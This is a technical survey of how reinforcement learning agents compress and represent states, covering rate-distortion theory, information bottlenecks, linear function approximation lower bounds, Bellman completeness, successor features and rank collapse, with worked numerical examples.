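The rate-distortion function gives the fewest bits a code can carry while the average loss stays at or below $D$. For an agent, the natural loss is lost reward. If the code leads to action $a$ in state $s$, the loss is $\max_{a'}Q^*(s,a') - Q^*(s,a)$, the return the agent gives up by choosing $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards.

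Suppose there are four equally likely states. The action *up* is correct in states 1 and 2, and *down* in states 3 and 4. A correct action earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A code that identifies the state takes 2 bits, but error-free action takes only 1. If the agent may err in a fraction $D$ of cases, the code must still reduce the uncertainty about the correct action from 1 bit to at most the entropy of an error, so

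$$R(D) = 1 + D\log_2 D + (1-D)\log_2(1-D).$$

| Error rate | Bits needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |

The first half-bit takes the agent from guessing to almost 90% accuracy, and the other half pays for the last 10%.

An encoder can reach 0.53 bits by reporting the correct action nine times in ten and, at random, the wrong one otherwise. A deterministic encoder can't make random errors. If it merges states 1, 2 and 3, it has an error rate of 25% and still carries 0.81 bits. Engineers can reach the limit without random errors by compressing long sequences as a unit, but an agent has to act on each state as it arrives. For a single decision, $R(D)$ is therefore a lower bound that a practical code may not reach.

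The size of the loss from each mistake matters as much as the error rate. Suppose a mistake loses 1 unit of reward in states 1 and 3, but only 0.01 in states 2 and 4. A code that gives the correct action in states 1 and 3 and a random one in the others carries 0.5 bits. An agent using it errs 25% of the time but loses only 0.0025 per decision on average. The code with a 10% error rate in every state carries slightly more information but loses about 0.05 per decision, twenty times as much.

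### The information bottleneck

Often nobody knows the right distortion. Tishby and colleagues give the example of speech, where a transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, but it is hard to say which distortions of the wave would leave the words intact. They proposed naming a second variable $Y$ that the code should preserve, such as the transcript, and minimising

$$I(Z;X) - \beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

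This is the information bottleneck. The number $\beta$ sets how many bits about $X$ the code may spend on a bit about $Y$. The best code satisfies

$$p(z\mid x) \propto p(z)\,\exp\bigl(-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid z)\,]\bigr),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q]$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ under $p$ and is zero only when the distributions agree. This divergence takes the place of the distortion. The equation defines the code only implicitly, because $p(z)$ and $p(y\mid z)$ depend on it, so Tishby and colleagues compute each part in turn from the others and repeat.

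A code can't contain more information about $Y$ than about $X$, since it depends on $Y$ only through $X$. When $\beta$ is below 1, the penalty for information about $X$ therefore exceeds the credit for information about $Y$, and the best code is a constant. If $Y$ is the correct action in the four-state example, the best code jumps from 0 bits to 1 as $\beta$ passes 1. The bottleneck also gives information about the correct action equal weight in all four states, even though a mistake loses only 0.01 in two of them.

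### Compressing states with a demonstrator

In 2019, Abel and five co-authors applied the bottleneck to state abstraction. Their aim was to minimise the number of codes plus $\beta$ times the value lost relative to a demonstrator, an agent that already acts well. They replaced this with an objective that is easier to optimise:

$$H(Z) + \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_Z(\cdot\mid \phi(s))\bigr].$$

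Here $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, $\rho_E$ records how often the demonstrator visits each state, and $\pi_Z$ is a policy that sees only the code. The algorithm, DIBS, starts from random codes and repeats three updates:

1. It gives each state the code $z$ with the highest score, which is $\log\rho(z)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between the demonstrator's policy in that state and the policy for $z$.
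2. It recomputes $\rho(z)$, the share of visits that fall under each code.
3. It sets the policy for each code to the demonstrator's average policy over the states that share it.

The $\log\rho(z)$ term gives a higher score to common codes, so rare codes tend to lose their states. Suppose code A covers states 1, 2 and 3 of the four-state example and code B covers state 4. The correct action in state 3 is *down*, which the policy for A chooses a third of the time. Keeping state 3 in A scores $\log_2\tfrac34 - \beta\log_2 3$, and moving it to B scores $\log_2\tfrac14$. Moving it scores higher exactly when $\beta$ exceeds 1.

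Abel tested DIBS on Four Rooms, an 11 × 11 grid divided by walls, where the agent earns 1 for reaching the far corner. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy but took a random action 5% of the time. With a single code, the resulting policy fell about 0.45 short of the demonstrator. Two codes were nearly enough to match it. At $\beta=1$ DIBS found four codes, roughly one for each direction of movement.

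A version with random codes hardly improved until $\beta$ reached 1, while DIBS improved steadily below that point. A constant code is optimal below 1, so the random-code version probably found the optimum while DIBS got stuck short of it. Abel conjectures instead that random codes are harder to search through. If DIBS starts with states 1 and 2 under one code and 3 and 4 under another, moving any single state doesn't improve the objective, even at $\beta=0.5$, where merging all the states would halve it. DIBS therefore keeps both codes, which give the agent a better policy than the optimal constant code would.

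Abel also claims that a small average divergence $k$ from the demonstrator limits the loss in value to $\sqrt{2k}$ times the highest possible value. This bound can fail because the proof leaves out the effect of one mistake on later steps. Suppose the demonstrator earns 1 at every step forever, and the compressed policy has a 1% chance per step of a mistake that ends all reward. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible value is 100 and $k$ is about 0.01, so the claimed limit is about 14, but the actual loss is about 50. A valid bound on the loss from the starting state needs another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

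When Q-learning used these codes in Four Rooms, the ones from $\beta=1$ gave the best results within 100 episodes. After 1,000 episodes, ordinary Q-learning on the full states had overtaken every compressed version, because it could still find the optimal policy, while their codes limited the policies they could express. In the Atari game Breakout, a neural version of the method imitated a trained agent through a code of 25 numbers. Its score rose with $\beta$ but levelled off below the trained agent's.

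The greatest limitation is that the method needs a demonstrator with a good policy before it can find the code. The method also preserves the demonstrator's habits. With four moves left in the paddle game, every first move is equally good, but if the demonstrator always heads straight for the fruit, the encoder uses bits to record which way it went.

### Paying for bits at every step

Another approach drops the demonstrator and limits the information that passes from state to action. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, survey models of this kind, which choose a policy to

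$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\bigl[Q^\pi(S,A)\bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad I(S;A)\le R.$$

If the action values are held fixed, the formula for the best code gives the policy $\pi(a\mid s)\propto p(a)\exp(\beta Q(s,a))$, where $p(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ overall. When the limit on bits is tight, $\beta$ is small and the agent behaves almost the same way in every state. As the limit loosens, the agent's policy approaches the optimal one.

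Lai and Gershman (2021), among others, model human and animal choice as such "policy compression". The formula predicts how errors should be distributed. Suppose *up* is correct three times in four, and the agent is allowed an overall error rate of 10%. This takes 0.34 bits. The agent should then err 2.5% of the time when *up* is correct and 32.5% of the time when *down* is, because $p(a)$ biases it towards the more common action. A person with a strong habit would make the same kind of error, so finding this bias isn't enough to confirm the theory. A better test would vary how often each action is correct and check whether the bias changes by the predicted amount.

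Over many steps, an early choice also affects how many bits later choices need. Tishby and Polani (2011) handled this by assuming a known model of the environment and splitting the trade-off between reward and information across its states. Suppose a narrow bridge leads to a reward of 10 and needs one bit of steering at each of five steps, while a wide road leads to a reward of 9 and needs none. If we subtract a penalty of 0.1 per bit from the reward, the bridge is worth 9.5 and the agent should take it. If the penalty is above 0.2 per bit, the agent should take the road, so the penalty changes how the agent behaves as well as what it encodes.

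Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, built a deep reinforcement learning agent, RPC, on this idea. At each step it subtracts from the reward a price $\lambda$ times

$$\log\phi(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1}) - \log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t).$$

The first term is large when the encoder picks out a specific code for the new state. The second reduces the total to the extent that a learned model $m$ had already predicted that code. A standard bottleneck compares each code with the same fixed distribution, so it counts the full number of bits every time. In the paddle game, the fruit's and paddle's columns take 4 bits per frame, or 16 over four frames. With the second term, the total is only the 4 bits from the first frame, because the fruit falls straight down and the paddle's column follows from the agent's own moves.

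The penalty also leaves out predictable information that is irrelevant to the task. If the background cycles through 1,024 scenes in a fixed order, encoding it adds 10 bits to the penalty in the first frame and none afterwards. The penalty still favours dropping the background, but much less strongly than if it counted 10 bits in every frame.

Eysenbach and colleagues report that their method earns up to five times the reward of a standard bottleneck at the same number of bits. They also prove that their objective is a lower bound on how well the policy would do "open loop", acting on the model's predictions without looking at the environment, so the agent can plausibly cope with missing observations. But an agent penalized for using information may also give up reward to avoid hard decisions. For example, they expect a driving agent trained this way to leave a larger gap to the car in front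 and not to overtake.

### What to learn when the environment is too large

So far the bits have described the agent's current state. An agent that starts out ignorant also has to learn how its environment works, and a complex environment may contain more information than the agent could ever acquire. In *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) therefore apply rate-distortion theory to the whole decision problem. The source is the unknown true MDP, and the code is a simpler MDP that the agent tries to learn in its place.

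Their distortion comes from value equivalence, which Grimm and colleagues defined in 2020. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $V$ that assigns a value to each state, a model $M$ gives the update

$$(B_M^\pi V)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[R_M(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_M}[V(s')]\bigr].$$

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$ if they give the same updates for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and $V$ in $\mathcal V$. If the sets contain all policies and all functions, only the true model is value equivalent to the environment, but smaller sets allow simpler models.

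Suppose the fruit is about to jump to column 1 or 3 with equal probability, but a simplified model has it always land in column 2. If the three columns are worth 0, 1 and 2, both models predict an average of 1, so they are equivalent for that value function. If column 2 is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, the true average is 0 but the simplified model predicts 1. Arumugam and Van Roy define the distortion between two models as the largest squared difference between their updates, over all states and all policies and value functions in the chosen sets. If the second value function is in the chosen set, the distortion is at least 1.

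The VSRL algorithm modifies posterior sampling, in which an agent draws one possible MDP from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that MDP during an episode and then updates its beliefs. In VSRL, the agent first simplifies the sampled MDP with the code that achieves the rate-distortion limit, then follows the best policy for the simplified MDP. It therefore explores only to learn the simplified MDP.

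They illustrate the benefit with a task made of $N$ smaller tasks, where the $n$th gives a reward of at most $1/n$ per step, and claim that learning a small number of them is enough when $N$ is large. This doesn't hold in general for these rewards. With a million tasks, an agent that learns only the first 1,000 can miss about 6.9 in reward per step, almost as much as the 7.5 it can get from those 1,000. The example works if the rewards shrink faster. If the maximum reward is $1/n^2$ instead, ignoring everything after the first 1,000 tasks loses at most 0.001 per step.

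Arumugam and colleagues report a performance guarantee for a related version, whose distortion $D$ is the squared error in optimal action values. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the expected total loss relative to an optimal agent is at most

$$\sqrt{\bar\Gamma K R(D)} + 2K(H+1)\sqrt{D},$$

where $\bar\Gamma$ is a finite constant. The first term is the cost of learning and grows more and more slowly. The second is the price of simplification, which the agent may pay in every episode. With $H=10$ and action values accurate to 0.01, it comes to 0.22 per episode, out of a highest possible return of 10. A coarse model is therefore a good choice for an agent with few episodes ahead of it, and a poor one for an agent with many. The guarantee is theoretical, and Arumugam and Van Roy leave the question of how to run their algorithm on practical problems to future work.

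### When to refine the code

An agent can also start with a coarse code and refine it as it learns. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* proposes a rule for when to do so, based on a bound on the error in the agent's values:

$$\text{value error} \le \frac{\text{learning error}+\text{abstraction error}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem. The abstraction error uses a bisimulation metric to measure how much the simplification distorts the original problem. Suppose the abstraction error is 0.05 and $\gamma=0.9$. Reducing the learning error from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the bound from 5.5 to 1. Eliminating the learning error would only lower the bound to 0.5, so at this point the agent switches to a finer code.

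The method needs no demonstrator, and it compresses both states and actions, with a separate penalty for each. Exact state bisimulation did not compress any of the tests below. The third column gives the share of state-action pairs that remained after exact matching with relabelled actions. The fourth gives the effective share for the first adaptive code that performed optimally, and the last gives that code's size in bits.

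| Task | State-action pairs | Exact matching | Adaptive code | Bits kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 95% | 32% | 9.0 of 10.7 |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33% | 16% | 8.9 of 11.6 |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 20% | 13% | 7.3 of 10.2 |

Most of the saving came from states in Four Rooms, from actions in Taxi, and from both in DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key to open a door. The savings look smaller in bits than in pairs. The code for Four Rooms kept an effective 37% of the states, whereas Abel's four codes equalled a few per cent of the number of cells in a similar grid. Preserving bisimulation distances requires a code to keep much more information than supporting the right action does.

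All the experiments used problems small enough to list every state. The algorithm minimises the average distortion, but the bound depends on the worst state, so a low average doesn't guarantee accurate values everywhere.

### Do bit penalties improve generalisation?

Many researchers penalise bits in the hope that an agent will ignore the peculiarities of its training environments. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, argue that this is especially useful early in training, when the agent has seen few states and can easily pick up accidental patterns. Their encoder outputs a random code, and the loss includes

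$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[p(z\mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\bigr],$$

where $\mathcal N(0,I)$ is a standard Gaussian distribution. Averaged over states, this divergence is at least $I(S;Z)$, so reducing it limits the number of bits.

Random codes can make an agent act badly and end an episode before it receives any reward, so Igl and colleagues turned the noise off when the agent collected data and when it estimated values. For policy updates, they mixed gradients computed with and without noise. They tested the method on Multiroom, a grid world with unlimited new layouts, and on Coinrun, a video game where the agent trains on a fixed set of levels and then plays new ones. The combined method clearly outperformed earlier ones on both. Coinrun is the better test of generalisation, because most earlier methods couldn't solve Multiroom.

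The gains may not come from carrying fewer bits. Igl and colleagues point out that without noise in the policy updates, their method reduces to an ordinary penalty on the size of the code's entries. Such a penalty doesn't limit information, since halving every entry leaves all the codes distinct.

*Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead raised the penalty gradually during training, so that the policy could learn before the noise became strong. The agents generalised better than a baseline in a maze and on three simulated control tasks. On the cart-pole task, the policy still worked when the task's parameters were more than ten times larger than in training. Eysenbach and colleagues also report that RPC's policies were more robust than other methods' policies and generalised well to new tasks. But RPC also changes which states the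 agent visits and trains a predictive model, so its results don't isolate the effect of the bit penalty.

Researchers dispute the broader theory that compression explains why deep networks generalise. *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) cites Saxe and colleagues (2019), who argued that the best-known evidence for the theory depended on a particular experimental set-up.

### Why fewer bits need not generalise better

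A sound argument for small codes is that they limit overfitting, provided the encoder is fixed before training. With three symbols and three actions, only 3³ = 27 deterministic policies are possible, so it is unlikely that any of them will do well in training purely by luck. For 500 independent training episodes and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a standard statistical bound gives 95% confidence that no policy's true average return is more than 0.08 below its training average. With 64 symbols the margin grows to 0.27. With all 65,536 states of the paddle game it exceeds 1, the full range of returns, so the bound is uninformative.

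In deep reinforcement learning, however, the encoder learns from the same episodes as the policy. If the encoder can map any state to any of three symbols, then the encoder and policy together can express every assignment of three actions to 65,536 states, so the small code doesn't rule out any policy.

Suppose the agent trains on 100 frames, each with a different background. One encoder compares the fruit's column with the paddle's and outputs "left", "overhead" or "right". Another memorises which of these outputs goes with each background. Both produce the same code on every training frame, so they carry the same number of bits and earn the same reward, but only the first works on a new background. A penalty on bits is the same for both, so which one the agent learns depends on the network and the variety of the training data.

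Using few bits also doesn't guarantee that an agent is robust. Eysenbach and colleagues argue that if an agent ignores 99.9% of its input bits, corrupting a random one is unlikely to affect it, but an agent that relies on a single sensor can't act well when that sensor fails. Suppose three sensors show the fruit's side and always agree in training. An encoder can copy one of them or take a majority vote, and either way the code carries 1 bit. If each sensor later reports the wrong side 10% of the time, independently of the others, the first encoder is wrong 10% of the time and the second only 2.8%.

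Igl and colleagues acknowledge that compression doesn't guarantee robustness when the data change. They consider robustness a reasonable assumption in most environments because the underlying rules, such as the laws of physics, stay the same. But the reward can change even under the same rules. In the four-state example, the original task needs only the bit that separates states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4. Suppose a new task requires *up* in states 1 and 3 and *down* in states 2 and 4. The compressed code gives no information about the correct action, so no policy that uses it can be right more than half the time, while the full 2-bit code still allows perfect play.

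Whether the agent should keep the second bit depends on how likely the new task is. If the new task makes up a fraction $q$ of future decisions, the bit adds $q/2$ to the average reward per decision. With a penalty of 0.1 per bit, the agent should keep it when $q$ exceeds 0.2. Training on the original task alone gives no information about $q$, but training on several tasks gives some. Abel built one abstraction for four versions of Four Rooms, each with the goal in a different corner, by merging two states only if they shared a code in every version. This abstraction keeps every distinction that the code for any single version makes.

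## Is a representation that keeps enough also easy to learn from?

A code can keep enough information and still be hard to learn from, like the random numbering of the paddle game's 64 relevant states. Suppose the agent estimates values as a weighted sum of the code's entries. If the random number is the only entry, the estimate can only rise or fall steadily from state 1 to state 64, so it fits almost no value function. With 64 entries, one for each state, a weighted sum fits any value function, but each weight affects only one state, so the agent learns nothing about a state until it visits it. If the code instead contains the random number and the state's optimal value, the second entry adds no information, because the number already determines the state, but the agent only has to learn one weight.

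All three codes carry 6 bits about the state, so mutual information doesn't distinguish them. They differ in how simply the values depend on the code. If action values are a weighted sum of $d$ features, $Q(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, one might hope that the amount of data the agent needs depends on $d$ and not on the number of states.

### A reward hidden in a tree

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, showed that learning from a good representation can still take a huge number of samples when the values are only approximately linear in it. In a version of their construction, the agent moves down a tree, turning left or right 20 times, and ends at one of $2^{20}$ (about a million) leaves. One leaf gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0.

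1. Give each leaf a feature vector of length 1, chosen so that the product of any two different vectors is between −0.1 and 0.1. Random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles, and $d \ge 8\ln k/\varepsilon^2$ features are enough for $k$ vectors with products of at most $\varepsilon$. Here that is about 11,100 features.
2. Use the rewarding leaf's own vector as the weights $\theta$. The estimate is then 1 for that leaf and within 0.1 of zero for every other.
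3. Do the same at each earlier level, where only one choice leads to the reward.

The values are now linear to within 0.1 for every policy, including the optimal one. But choosing these features doesn't require knowing where the reward is, so they don't help the agent find it. The agent has to try the leaves one by one, which takes about 524,000 episodes on average. With 40 turns, there are only twice as many features but about a trillion leaves.

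The problem stays just as hard if the agent knows the whole tree and lacks only the location of the reward. It would be easy if the values were exactly linear, because Wen and Van Roy proved in 2013 that an agent in a deterministic problem can then learn from a polynomial number of samples. Each unrewarded leaf would then give an equation, $\theta\cdot\phi = 0$, that removes one dimension of possible weights. With an error of 0.1, the agent learns only that $\theta\cdot\phi$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, which rules out almost nothing.

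Features that express the best policy exactly can be just as unhelpful. Suppose a single feature is +1 for *left* and −1 for *right*. The signs of the weights, one per level, then describe the path to the reward, but the agent still has a million combinations of signs to try. Du and colleagues prove a similar result for features that separate the best action from the others by a clear margin. They point out that an agent avoids this difficulty if it can watch an expert. In the tree, a single demonstration would be enough.

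### How good are these features?

Du and colleagues note that almost any choice of features makes the tree hard, and take this as a sign that the problem may arise in practice. In *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, Van Roy and Dong (2019) instead argue from the same fact that reaching an error of 0.1 is no evidence that features are informative, because features chosen without any knowledge of the reward can reach it too.

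They propose judging the error $\varepsilon$ and the number of features $d$ together, using the product $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, which is about 10.5 in the tree. They prove that when the product is at most 0.01, an agent choosing among any number of actions quickly finds one within ¼ of the best. With 11,100 features, the error would have to be at most about 0.0001. Uninformative features can't be that accurate in so few dimensions when there are many actions.

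Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, worked out the price of an imperfect fit. Their method measures the rewards of a few actions whose features cover all directions well, and fits the weights by least squares. Every other action's estimate is a combination of these measurements, so their errors can add up. The chosen action falls short of the best by at most

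$$2\varepsilon\bigl(1+\sqrt{2d}\bigr).$$

With $d = 100$ features and an error of $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the agent needs about 630 measurements and loses at most 0.03, however many actions there are. Bringing the loss close to $\varepsilon$ can require a number of measurements that grows exponentially with $d$.

The loss is larger over many steps. Lattimore and colleagues guarantee a policy whose loss is at most a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)^2$, given a simulator that can start from any state. Ignoring the constant, this bound for the same features is 1 at a discount of 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10, and 100 at a discount of 0.99, where the highest possible return is also 100.

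Ordinary prediction problems don't have this penalty, because a model tested on the same kind of examples it was trained on needs a small average error, and a few bad estimates barely affect the average. But an agent picks the action with the highest estimate, so it can end up picking the one action in a million that is badly overrated.

The difficulty can remain even when the optimal action values are an exact linear function of the features, as Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020). *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Windows on Theory's notes on a lecture by Kakade, gives this result as the reason even the reinforcement learning counterpart of linear regression remains unsolved.

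### Linear dynamics and Bellman completeness

The guarantees return if the features also describe how the environment changes. In a linear MDP, as Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, define it, the rewards and the transition probabilities are both linear in the features:

$$R(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta, \qquad P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\mu(s').$$

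The action values of every policy are then linear too, because

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\Bigl(\theta+\gamma\sum_{s'}\mu(s')V^\pi(s')\Bigr),$$

and the bracket doesn't depend on $s$ or $a$. Jin and colleagues use episodes of $H$ steps without discounting, where the same argument applies at each step. Their agent fits its weights to past experience and adds a bonus for feature directions it has rarely tried. Over $T$ steps, it loses at most on the order of $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ in reward compared with an optimal agent, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of states doesn't appear. Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, later reached the best possible rate up to such factors, after other researchers had found and fixed an error in their first version.

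Jin and colleagues also allow slightly non-linear dynamics. This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' lower bound, one version of which covers approximately linear transitions, but the two groups measure the error differently. Jin and colleagues limit the total error across all possible next states, while Du and colleagues limit only the error in each transition probability, and small errors across a million next states can add up to a large total.

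Linear dynamics are a demanding condition. In a deterministic environment, they require at least as many features as there are possible next states at a step, because a smaller set cannot predict each of those states with certainty. Each of the first three moves of the paddle game has 16 possible next positions, so each requires at least 16 features. If the background cycles through its 1,024 scenes in a fixed order, each move requires at least 16,384 features, nearly all of them to describe the background.

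Linear Bellman completeness is weaker. It requires only that when the agent updates a linear estimate, the result is linear again. For every $\theta$ there must be a $\theta'$ with

$$\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta' = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}\phi(s',a')\cdot\theta\Bigm| s,a\Bigr].$$

Bisimulation is the same condition for features that record only the action and which group of merged states the agent is in. A two-state example, after Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), shows that learning can diverge without completeness. State A has the feature 1 and state B the feature 2. Both lead to B, there are no rewards, and the discount is 0.9. A weight of 0 gives the correct values. But if the agent starts with a weight of 1, its estimate for B is 2, so the new target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in both states. The closest fit of the form $(w, 2w)$ to $(1.8, 1.8)$ has $w = 1.08$. The weight grows by 8% in every round,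 without limit.

Adding a constant feature fixes this, because the agent can then fit both targets exactly. But more features don't always help. An agent with no features would correctly estimate zero everywhere, and adding the feature (1, 2) causes the problem.

Under Bellman completeness, the number of samples an agent needs grows only polynomially with the number of features and the horizon, but it has been hard to find an algorithm that also runs in reasonable time. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, explain that the usual exploration bonuses are not linear in the features, so updating them produces an estimate that no linear function of the features can represent. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*,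 gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of actions, though its running time grows exponentially with that number.

Mhammedi and colleagues give an algorithm that handles many actions when transitions are deterministic. It works forward one step at a time and collects a small set of policies whose features span every direction the agent can reach. The case with both random transitions and many actions remains open.

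### Features built from the dynamics

None of these theorems says where the features come from. One source is the environment's own dynamics, which an agent can learn before it sees any reward. The successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993, describes each state by how often the agent will visit every state from there, with later visits counting for less:

$$M^\pi(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1[s_t=s']\Bigm| s_0=s\Bigr].$$

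If reward depends only on the state, multiplying these visits by the rewards gives the value, $V^\pi = M^\pi r$.

An agent moves along a chain of three states, stepping left or right with equal probability and staying put when it bumps into an end. With a discount of 0.9, the expected visits are as follows.

| Start | Visits to left end | Visits to middle | Visits to right end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
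| Left end | 4.36 | 3.10 | 2.54 |
| Middle | 3.10 | 3.79 | 3.10 |
| Right end | 2.54 | 3.10 | 4.36 |

If each visit to the right end gives a reward of 1, the last column contains the values of the three states. If the reward moves to the middle state, the middle column contains them.

The full table needs as many numbers per state as there are states, so researchers often keep only its main eigenvectors. These are also eigenvectors of the transition matrix, and Mahadevan called features of this kind "proto-value functions" in 2005. The chain has three: the constant (1, 1, 1) with eigenvalue 1, the slope (1, 0, −1) with 0.5, and the peak (1, −2, 1) with −0.5. In the successor representation, an eigenvalue $\lambda$ becomes $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, which gives weights of 10, 1.82 and 0.69. An agent with room for two features would therefore drop the peak. (Linear self-prediction, which ranks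 eigenvectors by absolute value, has no reason to prefer the slope to the peak.)

| Location of the reward | True values | Best fit with the constant and the slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right end | 2.54, 3.10, 4.36 | 2.42, 3.33, 4.24 |
| Middle | 3.10, 3.79, 3.10 | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 |

The two features work well for a reward at one end. For a reward in the middle, the error is at most 0.46, but the fitted values are the same in every state, so the agent can't use them to choose a direction. Eigenvectors with large weights vary gradually along the chain, so they suit rewards that also vary gradually.

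The table also depends on the policy. If the agent always moves right, it never visits the left end from the middle, so this policy's table gives a reward there no value, although the agent could simply walk to it. Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, address this by storing the futures of several policies. They replace visits to states with discounted totals of chosen features $f$:

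$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)\Bigm| s_0=s,a_0=a\Bigr].$$

If a new reward is a weighted sum of the same features, $r=f\cdot w$, then $Q^\pi=\psi^\pi\cdot w$, so the agent can evaluate all its stored policies without further experience. It then picks the action with the highest value under any of them.

Let $f$ record whether the agent is at the left end, in the middle or at the right end, and suppose the agent has stored the policies "always left" and "always right". From the middle, "always left" gives a total of 9 for the left-end feature, and "always right" gives 9 for the right-end feature. If the reward is 3 at the left end and 2 at the right end, the agent compares $9 \times 3 = 27$ with $9 \times 2 = 18$ and goes left. If instead the reward is 1 in the middle and 0 at both ends, either policy collects 1 and never returns to the middle. But the agent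 chooses between the policies again at every step, so it returns to the middle each time it leaves and collects 5.26, the highest total any policy can achieve.

The method depends on the choice of $f$. If $f$ recorded only the two ends, no weights could describe a reward for the middle. For a new reward, picking among stored policies is guaranteed to do at least as well as each of them, but in general it is not guaranteed to give the best behaviour.

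### Representing the values of every policy

An agent passes through many policies as it learns, and a good set of features should be able to express the value of each. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare et al., 2019) treats this as a geometric problem. With three states, a value function is a point in three-dimensional space, and the value functions of all policies form a solid with flat faces or edges. The value functions that two features can express lie on a plane. The best two features are those whose plane is as close as possible to the point of the solid furthest from it.

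Suppose the agent can now choose its moves and gets a reward of 1 at the right end of the chain. If it always moves right, the state values are (8.1, 9, 10), which the constant and the slope fit to within 0.04. Another policy stays at the right end if it starts there but moves left from the middle. Its values are (0, 0, 10), and the fit from the same two features is off by 3.3 in the middle state. Features that fit the values of sensible policies well may therefore fit those of other policies badly.

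Bellemare and colleagues showed that fitting a finite set of extreme points, which they call adversarial value functions, is enough. Each belongs to a deterministic policy that makes value as high as possible in some states and as low as possible in others. An encoder can train by predicting these functions, but it then uses some of its capacity on policies that no improving agent would follow. An agent that needed only the optimal values could use a single feature, (8.1, 9, 10), but it would have to solve the problem to find that feature.

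### Nearby codes, nearby values

Neural networks don't have to be linear in their features, so a looser condition may be more relevant to them. Echchahed and Castro list continuity among the properties of a good representation: codes that lie close together should have similar values. Formally, there should be a modest constant $K$ such that

$$|V(s)-V(s')| \le K\,\|\phi(s)-\phi(s')\|.$$

They credit the point to Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, who in 2021 compared ways of measuring distance between states by checking which value functions are continuous under each. If distances between codes equal bisimulation distances, the condition holds with $K=1$ for optimal values, meaning that the optimal values of two states differ by at most the distance between their codes.

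The constant $K$ determines how close an example must be to a state to give a good estimate of its value. If the 64 randomly numbered states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbouring codes are about 0.016 apart. One may lead to a certain catch and the next to a certain miss, a difference of 2 in value, so $K$ can be 126. To estimate a value to within 0.1, the agent then needs an example within 0.0008, so it must visit every state. If $K$ were 2, an example within 0.05 would be enough, and ten evenly spaced examples would cover the whole range. This advantage shrinks quickly in higher dimensions. With five such numbers in the code, an evenly spaced grid would need 100,000 examples.

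$K$ means little without the scale of the code, since multiplying every code by 100 divides $K$ by 100 without making learning easier. Smooth values also don't imply a smooth policy. In a long corridor with equal rewards at both ends, states just left and right of the centre have almost the same value but opposite best actions. Echchahed and Castro also want action probabilities to change smoothly, but in this corridor that would make an agent near the centre sometimes walk towards the slightly more distant reward.

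### When features lose rank

A network that starts with varied features may lose them during training. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kumar and colleagues measured the effective rank of the features in the last hidden layer of value networks. Effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that add up to at least 99% of the sum of them all. Each singular value measures how strongly the features vary along one independent direction. If four features have singular values of 10, 1, 0.05 and 0.05, the first two account for 99.1% of the sum, so the effective rank is 2. Kumar and colleagues found that the effective rank fell as training continued, and that performance often fell with it.

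Their explanation is that a value network trains on targets computed from its own earlier estimates. Gradient descent tends to fit those targets using few directions in the representation. The next targets come from this simplified network, so the representation uses fewer and fewer directions as training continues.

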